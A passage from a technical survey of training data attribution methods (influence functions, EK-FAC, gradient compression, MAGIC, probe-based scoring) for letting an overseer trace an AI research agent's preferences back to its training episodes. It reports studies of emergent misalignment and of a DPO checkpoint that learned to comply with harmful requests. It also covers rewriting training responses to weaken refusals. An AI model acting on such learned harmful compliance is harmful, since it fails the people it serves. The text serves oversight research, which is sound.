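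The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times $S$. To apply the inverse, software arranges the layer's part of the target gradient as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. The largest layers of Qwen2.5-32B have 5,120 inputs and 27,648 outputs or the reverse. The full curvature matrix for one of these layers would take 80 petabytes, but $A$ and $S$ together take 3.2 GB.

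The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ of the two factors but measures the curvature along each combined direction afresh. With these measurements in a matrix $\Lambda$, the damped product is

$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top,$$

where the division is entry by entry. In 2023, EK-FAC brought influence scores to a language model with 52 billion parameters. It still needs a lot of memory. For the layer above, the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ hold 6.6 times as many numbers as the weights themselves.

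### Compressing the gradients

An overseer who has already chosen a target function does not need to store gradients. The software can hold $v$ in memory, compute each episode's gradient, take the dot product and discard the gradient. This works well for a single research preference. Storing gradients helps when the overseer keeps asking new questions, because each one would otherwise require another pass over all the episodes. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on GPT-2. Scoring the training set for 487 targets took 20 hours with EK-FAC without stored gradients and 287 seconds with the paper's most accurate compressed index, which filled 511 GiB.

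**Random projection** compresses a layer's gradient matrix from both sides, as $P_{\text{out}}^\top\,(\nabla_W L)\,P_{\text{in}}$, with fixed random matrices $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$. If each side is reduced to 64 dimensions, the compressed gradient has 4,096 numbers per layer. Qwen2.5-32B has 448 linear layers in its attention and feed-forward blocks, so an episode takes 3.7 MB at two bytes per number. Storing 100,000 episodes then takes 367 GB instead of 6 petabytes. Dot products between projected gradients approximate those between the full gradients, with an error that shrinks as the projection gets larger.

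**Sketching** takes even less computation. A CountSketch assigns every entry of the gradient to one of a fixed number of buckets, gives it a random sign and sums the entries in each bucket. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used 65,536 buckets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. An earlier version of the code kept only the first 65,536 entries of the gradient. Those covered about 43 rows of the token-embedding table and left out the tokens whose behaviour the experiment studied, so every score was meaningless. A CountSketch avoids this problem because it uses every entry of the gradient.

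**Low-rank storage** compresses the projected matrix further. Li and colleagues approximate it as $uv^\top$, a column times a row, so a $64\times64$ matrix takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, the approximation kept 74% of the squared size of the gradients in attention layers and 55% in feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, it kept only 38% and 30%. But they found that, for the same storage, a larger projection with a cruder approximation ranked examples better than a smaller projection stored exactly.

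Larger projections make the curvature matrix a bottleneck again, since it has $D\times D$ entries for a projected gradient of length $D$. Li and colleagues therefore keep only the $r$ strongest directions of the matrix of training gradients, as the columns of $V_r$, with their strengths in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_r$. The inverse then has a closed form:

$$(V_r\Sigma_r^2V_r^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda I-\frac1{\lambda^2}V_r\Big(\Sigma_r^{-2}+\frac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}V_r^\top.$$

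With both steps, they indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B. To their knowledge, this is the first reusable influence index at that scale. Building the index took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, and its size was 334 or 1,335 GiB, depending on the settings. Scoring all the examples for 1,000 targets then took 4 to 14 minutes.

### Replacing the gradients

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids most of the gradient computation. It computes gradients for a sample of texts, using only a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to a frozen model. It then trains a 68-million-parameter encoder to turn each text into a vector, so that the cosine between two texts' vectors approximates the cosine between their gradients. The encoder processed examples 35 times faster than a projection method on the 4-billion-parameter target model, and 18 times faster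 than the same method on a smaller stand-in.

Setting up the encoder takes time, so it saves time overall only when there are enough examples. Compared with gradient methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in, it began to save time after 7,100 examples for one method and 25,000 for another. The 8,700 ideas of Si and colleagues would therefore be a borderline case. The encoder also did much worse on kinds of data that were not in its training set. An agent's proposals change as it learns, so an encoder fitted to early episodes might rank late ones badly. The encoder's only input is the text, so someone would also have to multiply its scores by each rollout's advantage afterwards.

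Dagli and colleagues' STRIDE method replaces gradients with small corrections to a frozen model's activations. It learns one correction for each of many overlapping subsets of the data, then looks for a sparse set of per-example scores that explains how the corrections change a prediction. The largest setting had about 11.4 million examples, far more than any research agent's run, but the models in the main experiments had at most 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE trains each correction to make its subset's text more likely. That suits ordinary fine-tuning, but GRPO should make a rollout with a negative advantage less likely, so STRIDE would need a different objective for GRPO.

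### What the 2026 libraries can run

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for its attribution library on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs and sequences of 512 tokens. The last column below converts the EK-FAC speeds into the time for 100,000 episodes of 8,192 tokens, the longest output that Si and colleagues allowed. This assumes the same speed per token, which is optimistic because attention takes more compute per token on long sequences.

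| Model size | Sequences per second | Hours for 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 5.3 |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 28 |
| 72 billion | 7.2 | 62 |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 79 |

Scoring with plain dot products ran at 6.9 sequences per second on the largest model, so at that size computing the gradients takes most of the time and the curvature adds little. Each run projected each layer's factors to 64 dimensions and scored only 512 sequences, so although these runs set the record for model size, the Apertus index covers more data.

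At the 32-billion speed, the whole pre-training run by Si and colleagues would take about 10 GPU-hours to score. Its experiments, at 25 minutes on eight GPUs each, would have taken up to 29,000 GPU-hours. So for an agent that runs real experiments, attribution takes little compute compared with the research. Pre-training data is harder to score. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on GPT-2-sized models with up to 5.6 billion training tokens, used a sample of 5 million sentences because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much compute.

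Bergson, an open-source library that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe, can either store gradients on disk or stream them. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs it completed plain dot products for a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC for a 14-billion-parameter one. It can also build a target gradient from sampled rollouts. A judge model gives each rollout a reward for showing the behaviour of interest, and Bergson computes a GRPO-style gradient for the group. Suppose the reward is 1 for the favoured kind of proposal and 0 for any other, and a share $p$ of the $n$ rollouts are favoured. Then

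$$\sum_{i=1}^n (r_i-p)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)=n\,p(1-p)\big[\text{favoured average}-\text{other average}\big],$$

which is the sampled gradient of the log-odds times a constant. So the library can already handle the natural target function for a research preference.

Bergson uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. This changes only the scale of the target. But using the same loss to score rollouts from a standard GRPO run gives groups whose rollouts earned similar rewards less weight than they had in training.

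Qwen3-30B, the model that Si and colleagues trained, is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Quirke and colleagues report that Bergson does not track the experts when a model stores their weights in the recent fused format. Most of such a model's weights are in its experts, so the scores would then leave out most of the weights that training could have changed. The dattri-LLM library has a fallback for unsupported layers, but the fallback captures only one gradient per batch, so scoring rollouts separately would require putting each one in its own batch.

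Faster methods are not necessarily less accurate. Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16 updates, repeated the run without each of 50 sequences in turn, and compared the measured changes with the scores. SOURCE took 7.8 hours and reached a rank correlation of 0.275. An AdamW version of the unrolled formula, computed on a random selection of gradient entries, took 103 seconds and reached 0.639. There is less evidence for the largest models because retraining them repeatedly is impractical. Li and colleagues instead trained Apertus-70B for one more step on its highest-scoring examples and checked whether the target became more likely. Like the PBRF, that test concerns a change to the finished model rather than a training run without the examples.

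### Long episodes

Li and colleagues cut the Apertus examples off at 512 tokens. Doing the same to a research agent's rollouts could ruin the analysis. Each rollout in the runs by Si and colleagues ended with the idea, so the first 512 tokens of a long rollout might contain only reasoning. The gradient has to cover both the reasoning and the idea, because training used both.

Length also affects which form of the gradient takes less storage. Software can store the layer's inputs and output gradients for all $T$ tokens, which takes $T(M+P)$ numbers, or sum over the tokens and store the finished matrix, which takes $MP$ numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that the first form is smaller only if $T<MP/(M+P)$. For the 5,120-by-27,648 layer, the threshold is 4,320 tokens, so the first form is smaller for a 512-token text and the matrix is smaller for an 8,192-token episode. After projection to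 64 by 64, the threshold drops to 32 tokens, so the matrix is nearly always smaller. Its size does not depend on $T$, so a longer episode takes more computation but no more storage.

Agents that run code also read tool outputs, such as error messages and training logs. Developers usually exclude these tokens from the loss because the agent did not write them. The attribution software has to exclude them from the loss too, but keep them in the input, since the agent's later words depend on them and the gradient flows back through them. Nautiyal handled prompt tokens, a similar case, by using a single loss function for training and attribution, so that the two losses could not differ.

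In a long episode, only a small share of the tokens may matter. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught models invented facts and found that the evidence for each fact was in a few tokens of a document, while the usual score averaged over all of them. In one test, plain dot products recovered 1% of the documents that had taught a fact. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, and replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds of each token, raised this to 100%. Scoring so few tokens could help an overseer find the relevant passage in a long rollout. But GRPO trains on all of the agent's tokens, so a score based on ten of them does not estimate the effect of the whole rollout.

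### What a training run has to log

Much of the information that attribution needs exists only during training. Nautiyal's training logs held hashes of the rollouts instead of their text, so the per-rollout analysis had to use new rollouts from a saved checkpoint. The new rollouts could show whether a method can distinguish between kinds of rollout, but the model had not been trained on them.

The sizes below are for a 30-billion-parameter model and 100,000 episodes of 8,192 tokens, trained in 781 updates of 128 rollouts each.

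| What to keep | Why attribution needs it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, with a mark on those that count towards the loss | To recompute each gradient | 4 GB |
| Each token's log-probability when sampled | To reproduce the ratio and clipping in GRPO | 3 GB |
| Rewards, groups, advantages and update numbers | To weight each gradient as training did | A few MB |
| Projected gradients, taken during training | To score episodes at the weights they changed | 367 GB |
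| Weights and optimizer state, for one update | To follow an effect through later updates | 360 GB |

Text and rewards take up almost no storage, and the original episodes can't be scored without them. The weights and optimizer states for all 781 updates take up 281 terabytes. Bergson includes MAGIC, an exact form of unrolled differentiation, and can recompute most of the states from a few saved ones. The number of saved states grows with the square root of the number of updates, which here would mean roughly 28 states and 10 terabytes. GPU memory is a tighter limit than storage. In tests by Liu and colleagues, MAGIC ran on GPT-2 but needed more than the 183 GB on a B200 GPU for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

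The optimizer state matters because AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient according to that entry's recent history. The same rollout can therefore move the weights differently at different points in training. Random projection mixes the entries, which makes this rescaling impossible afterwards. Liu and colleagues instead keep a random selection of the original entries and rescale them during training, while the optimizer state is still in memory.

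Capturing gradients during training also avoids reloading old checkpoints later. The dattri-LLM library can do this without changes to the GRPO trainer, and Quirke and colleagues estimate that Bergson's version for ordinary training adds 17% to the running time. The software has to save a separate gradient for each rollout, because one gradient per update would give all 128 rollouts in a group the same score. It also has to save the projection's random seed, because a target gradient computed months later can be compared with the saved gradients only if it is projected with the same random matrices.

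## How accurate are the scores on fixed training data?

Attribution software can score every episode of a long run in about a day, but the scores may be wrong. The direct way to check them is to remove some of the data, retrain, and compare the actual change in the target function with the estimated change. This is simplest with a fixed collection of examples, because removing one doesn't change the others. Researchers who have run this check report correlations from below zero to 0.97. Part of that spread comes from differences in what they held constant when they retrained.

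### Early failures

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested influence estimates on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained the networks on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, then retrained from the final weights to measure the actual effects of the most influential examples. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations.

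Numerical shortcuts could not explain most of this, because the Hessian was exact. Basu and colleagues point to the curvature of the loss, which rose with network depth and made first-order estimates less accurate. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, they found that even the retraining results were noisy, so a low correlation there could mean either a bad estimate or a bad measurement. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the validation procedures used in such experiments.

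The scores seemed even less accurate for language models. For one test in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and some harmless ones. They then checked whether the training example that scored highest for a harmful answer from the model was itself harmful. With 20 harmless examples, three gradient-based methods were right at least 92.5% of the time. With 230, they were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, although a random choice would be right 8% of the time. A method that compared the model's internal representations of the texts, without using gradients, was right 97.7% of the time.

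Accuracy so far below chance suggests a systematic fault. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have ranked at the top for every query. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, the loose connection between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

However, their test assumes that the harmful examples are the influential ones. This is reasonable for the harmful examples as a group, since harmful prompts succeeded against the model 90% of the time after training on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, and 0.5% of the time after training on harmless data alone. But the test did not measure the effect of removing any single example, so a method that only matches texts by topic would do well on it even if it could not predict that effect.

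### Treating the seed as part of the question

Retraining on the same data with a new seed gives a different model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Let $X$ be the target function after training on all the data with a random seed, and $Y$ the target function after training without example $z$. The influence of $z$ can then be any measure of the difference between the two distributions, such as

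$$\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[X],\qquad \mathrm{Var}[Y]-\mathrm{Var}[X],\qquad W_2(X,Y).$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests only the difference in means.

In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point moved the mean prediction most, while removing a different point changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing the second point shifted the mean only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining without those digits did reduce it.

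The difference between an episode's effect on the mean and its effect on the distribution across seeds could matter for a research preference. Suppose that with a certain episode in the training data, half of all seeds lead an agent to propose only LayerNorm and the other half lead it to propose only checkpoint averaging. Without the episode, every seed leads to an even mixture of the two. The average share of LayerNorm proposals is 50% either way, so the episode's influence on the mean is zero, even though it determines whether the agent proposes only one idea or both.

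Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out tests are noisy, so a poor result on one is not necessarily evidence against influence functions. As a rough illustration, suppose the log-odds of the favoured ideas have a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds, and removing one episode shifts the mean by 0.01. With $n$ runs with the episode and $n$ without it, the standard error of the difference is $0.3\sqrt{2/n}$. It would take 7,200 runs on each side for the shift to equal two standard errors. For a group of episodes whose removal shifts the mean by 0.3, eight runs on each side would be enough.

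They also weaken the old objection that influence functions need a loss with a single minimum. They prove that, if the learning rate decays suitably and the loss meets certain conditions, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence-function estimate at whichever local minimum the run reaches. The two estimates can still differ in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression test, their correlation rose to about 0.9 late in training. This result gives less support for using influence functions on a short run that stops well before any minimum.

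Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the opposite approach and remove the randomness. For a prediction $\hat f$ of the target function $f$ after training on some subset of the data, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f].$$

No attribution method can reduce the last term, but Ilyas and Engstrom make it zero by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data. The question is then how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

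Their method gives each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss, equal to 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is absent, and predicts

$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i (w_i-1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

MAGIC computes the exact derivatives of a model's output with respect to the weights of its training examples by working backwards through every step of training. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of an image classifier, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC gave values of the wrong order of magnitude.

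The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because they estimate an average over seeds or a local change to the finished model. Still, the 0.97 result shows that the effects of removing data from a language model can be highly predictable when nothing else varies. Accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the formula is a straight-line approximation around the full training set.

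Each target function takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. That is a lot for thousands of test examples, but an overseer investigating one research preference needs only one target. Averaging the results over several seeds would give scores for a typical run.

Training also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were enough to fix this, but the data from those steps isn't scored. Research agents usually start from a pretrained model, as the Gemma test did, so they may not need this step.

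### How errors grow during training

Approximate unrolling can score new targets without repeating MAGIC's pass through the whole training run for each one. To measure how much accuracy the approximations lose, Deng and colleagues removed one example from one update, repeated the rest of the run with the same data, and compared the result with the estimate.

They divide the errors by source. **Configuration errors** arise when the formula does not match the training procedure, for instance when it assumes plain SGD but the developers used AdamW. **Algorithmic errors** come from the first-order approximation. **System errors** come from floating-point arithmetic and from GPUs that don't give identical results each time. System errors also affect retraining.

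The table gives the rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small digit classifier | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
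| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The scores were more accurate in every case when the formula matched the optimizer used in training. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifier with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the order reversed, and the SGD formula reached 0.939 while the AdamW formula reached 0.447. The AdamW formula therefore has no general advantage, and an overseer needs to know which optimizer trained the agent.

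Once the optimizer matched, system errors were small, and nearly all the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of how the weights would change. This first-order error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move the weights further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds. It also accumulates over the updates that follow the removal.

For GPT-2, the effect of longer training depended on the learning rate. Doubling the data from 512 to 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens increased the number of updates from 48 to 96. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$.

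All of these runs had fewer than 100 updates. The pre-training run by Si and colleagues lasted 68 epochs, which is a similar length if each epoch was one update, but the estimates could be much less accurate for longer runs. Within each run, they were most accurate for examples from the last few updates and least accurate for those from the beginning. This is a problem for an overseer, because the episodes that started a collapse probably came early.

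Deng and colleagues offer a way to tell which scores to distrust. For each weight $i$, they estimate that the error added at one step scales as

$$\eta\left[\frac{|d|^2}{s_i}+\left(\frac{c_i}{s_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the estimated displacement of all the weights caused by removing the example, $c_i$ is the resulting change in the batch's gradient for weight $i$, and $s_i$ is the square root of AdamW's running average of that gradient squared. Adding up these errors over the run gives a warning value for each example without any retraining. In two digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well for a language model, and Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

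Another remedy is to estimate effects only a few training steps ahead. The estimates were nearly perfect over very short horizons, even at high learning rates. When Deng and colleagues used them to choose training data for a digit classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. Estimates over a short horizon can show what the agent learned from an episode at the time, but not whether it retained this to the end of training.

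### What the top-scoring examples have in common

An overseer would probably look first at the episodes with the highest scores, and a good rank correlation over random subsets does not guarantee that those episodes are the relevant ones. *Under the Influence* tests this by controlling which properties appear in the training data. For each property, it trains one GPT-2-type model on a whole corpus and another only on the sentences that lack the property.

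Four of the properties are grammatical. They cover quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars", but not "there are all cars"), reflexive pronouns that match their subject, word order in certain questions, and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. The rest are facts linking two entities, such as Paris and France. The largest corpus for grammar had 5.6 billion tokens, and a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia provided a second test for facts.

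Each test item pairs a correct sentence with one or more incorrect ones. The analysis uses only items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, which is good reason to think the removed sentences taught the model the answer. In the largest model, filtering reduced accuracy on words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%.

Facts were harder to isolate. Filtering lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, which left 261 usable facts for the Wikipedia model and 52 for the other. The experiment used one seed and ordered the data differently for the two models, so some items may have qualified by chance.

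The paper compares three ways of handling the curvature. GradSim leaves it out and takes the cosine between compressed gradients. TrackStar estimates it from the gradients of the training and test sentences. K-FAC uses the factored approximation described earlier, adapted to compressed gradients. Each training sentence's score is its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

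For quantifiers after "there", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property. The figure was at most 51% for questions and for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives. For facts, it was 35% with the general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest.

Very few of the five million candidate sentences mention both entities in a given fact, so even 26% is far above chance. But BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found sentences with reflexives 100% of the time, because the test pairs differ in a word such as "himself" and searching for that word is enough to find them.

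High scores can also come from a feature that tends to occur alongside the one of interest. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both. In an overlapping category, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a city name followed by a date. The paper attributes these fragments to dividing each gradient by its norm, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

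The same co-occurrence problem could easily arise with research agents. In the run by Si and colleagues, LayerNorm proposals spread as the agent's reasoning got shorter. If the LayerNorm proposals used in the target function also have shorter reasoning than the alternatives, the top-scoring episodes might be those that taught the agent to reason briefly rather than to propose LayerNorm. Matching the proposals closely would not fully solve the problem, since it arose in *Under the Influence* even with closely matched sentence pairs.

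A top-scoring example without the property may still be a real cause. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Dai and colleagues removed sentences that gave this kind of indirect evidence, and their models' accuracy depended on those sentences. The share of top examples with the expected property therefore measures how recognisable the evidence is, and can understate the scores' accuracy.

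### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on the scores changes a model's behaviour. Their main target was abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 instruction-tuning examples by their influence on the log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 such questions. They then selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should weaken it.

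For each group, they retrained four models from the same starting points with the data in the same order. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. Some rewritten responses declined to answer and others agreed to comply.

Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of deleting or doubling training examples, but neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable during training, did not consistently exceed those of changing random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the examples' weights by other amounts or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples did not help.

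Rewriting had much larger effects, which grew with the number of examples. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined after Luo and colleagues replaced 1,600 responses with abstentions.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
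| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Examples from both ends of the ranking beat randomly selected ones in all four models. In three of them, the examples expected to weaken abstention gave the larger gain, possibly because there was more to change in their original responses.

A second test, on refusing harmful requests, gave a similar result. On one safety benchmark, the unmodified OLMo2-7B scored 84.1%. Deleting the examples from either end of the ranking gave 82.5%, and deleting random ones gave 80.6%. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as compliant responses cut the score to 41.6%, while rewriting random ones cut it to 63.1%.

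Luo and colleagues conclude that the scores find useful places to intervene even when reweighting has little effect. This is useful for changing a model, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour, because rewriting introduces 1,600 new responses. The success of rewriting shows that training on new responses to those prompts carries over well to the target behaviour. The deletion test is the one that checks whether the original responses produced the behaviour, and the scores did poorly on it.

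This contrasts with MAGIC's near-perfect predictions for a model of similar size. EK-FAC is a much cruder approximation, which could account for some of the difference. The outcomes also differ, since Ilyas and Engstrom predicted a continuous loss and Luo and colleagues counted abstentions, which may not change when the log-probability moves slightly. A high rank correlation also does not require large effects. With the seed fixed, a method can correctly rank changes that are too small to notice in the model's behaviour.

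Deleting data can also remove only what the model learned from that data. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so those models could have learned grammar only from the corpus. The models in the abstention experiment had already been pre-trained and may have learned some of the behaviour then. The same would apply to an agent built on Qwen3-30B, since that model already leaned towards the two favoured ideas before RL.

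## Can broad tendencies be traced to fine-tuning data?

A model usually learns a fact, such as the capital of France, from sentences that state it, so an attribution method can look for those sentences. A research preference is a broader tendency. An agent can come to favour LayerNorm proposals without ever reading that LayerNorm is a good idea, if thousands of rewards each make such proposals slightly more likely. The closest well-studied cases are habits that chat models pick up in fine-tuning, such as agreeing with the user or refusing harmful requests. Researchers have traced a few of these habits to particular examples. For others, removing the examples with the highest attribution scores worked no better than removing random ones.

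### A harmful habit in preference data

The clearest success is in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which Xiao and Aranguri wrote for the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied OLMo 2 7B, a model with public training data and checkpoints. Its developers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one.

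DPO had an unwanted side effect. Both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also specified "no more than 50 words", the SFT checkpoint still refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of samples.

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri built a *probe*, a direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour. They collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO checkpoint complied, and ran both checkpoints' responses through the SFT checkpoint. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the average activation at layer 20 for prompt $p$ and response $r$. The probe is the average difference

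$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\big[\bar a(p_k,r_k^{\text{DPO}})-\bar a(p_k,r_k^{\text{SFT}})\big],$$

and the score of a training pair with accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$ is

$$\cos\big(v,\ \bar a(p,r^+)-\bar a(p,r^-)\big).$$

A high score means the pair's preference for the accepted response points in the same direction as the behaviour. Adding $v$ to the SFT checkpoint's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction, so the direction was fairly specific to this behaviour.

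In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, with no noticeable loss in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. The swapped pairs are new training data, like the rewritten responses in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, so this larger reduction is weaker evidence that the original pairs caused the behaviour.

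Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 GPU-hours, or $30, because it needs only forward passes. LESS, the gradient method in the comparison, took 128 GPU-hours, or $320, because it trains a LoRA adapter and then computes a gradient for every pair at several checkpoints. An LLM judge that scored each response for toxicity cost $500. However, LESS and the judge both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size, which matters to an overseer who wants a short list of episodes to read.

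### From influence functions to probes

A probe score looks quite different from an influence function, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that a chain of approximations connects them. They start by changing the target function. It no longer measures the probability of a chosen response, but how strongly a test prompt $x$ activates a concept's direction $v$:

$$f_v(\theta)=v^\top a(x,\theta).$$

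Let $J_x$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, for the test prompt and for a training example $z$. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the activations. The chain rule gives $\nabla f_v=J_x^\top v$ and $\nabla L(z)=J_z^\top g_z$. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means $z$ strengthened the concept, the influence formula becomes

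$$-v^\top J_x H^{-1}J_z^\top g_z.$$

This is *Concept Influence*. Replacing $H^{-1}$ and then $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity matrix leaves $-v^\top g_z$, which measures whether training on $z$ pushes the activations along $v$. A substitute for $-g_z$ that takes less compute is the activation for the training response minus the activation for the response the model would have given. The *vector filter* takes the least compute because it drops the model's own response and keeps only $v^\top a(z)$.

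On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and an ordinary influence function took 1,161, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The version with the model's own responses took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57. The product $J_xJ_z^\top$ measures how far a change to the weights made for $z$ carries over to $x$, but the two faster methods assume that it carries over equally well from every example.

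Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. Their four datasets were half benign and half faulty. When they filtered the data and retrained the model, Concept Influence did best on all four. The scores that need less compute did well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, which resembled the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely on mathematical mistakes, which were unlike the test questions.

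They also fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised a conversation benchmark score from 38 to 67 and an "evil" score, out of 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The filter clearly chose useful data, but training on the full dataset had caused little harm to begin with.

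An overseer could build a probe for a research preference, such as a preference for LayerNorm, from the difference in activations between proposals that use LayerNorm and proposals that don't. In GRPO, the natural counterpart of "accepted minus rejected" is the sum of activations over a group's responses, with each response weighted by its advantage, $\sum_i\hat A_i\,\bar a(q,y_i)$. Without this weighting, a LayerNorm proposal that crashed would score as high as one that succeeded.

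### When filtering does no better than chance

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that a model picks up from ordinary fine-tuning data by filtering that data. They trained a LoRA adapter for OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the model's SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that had changed, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

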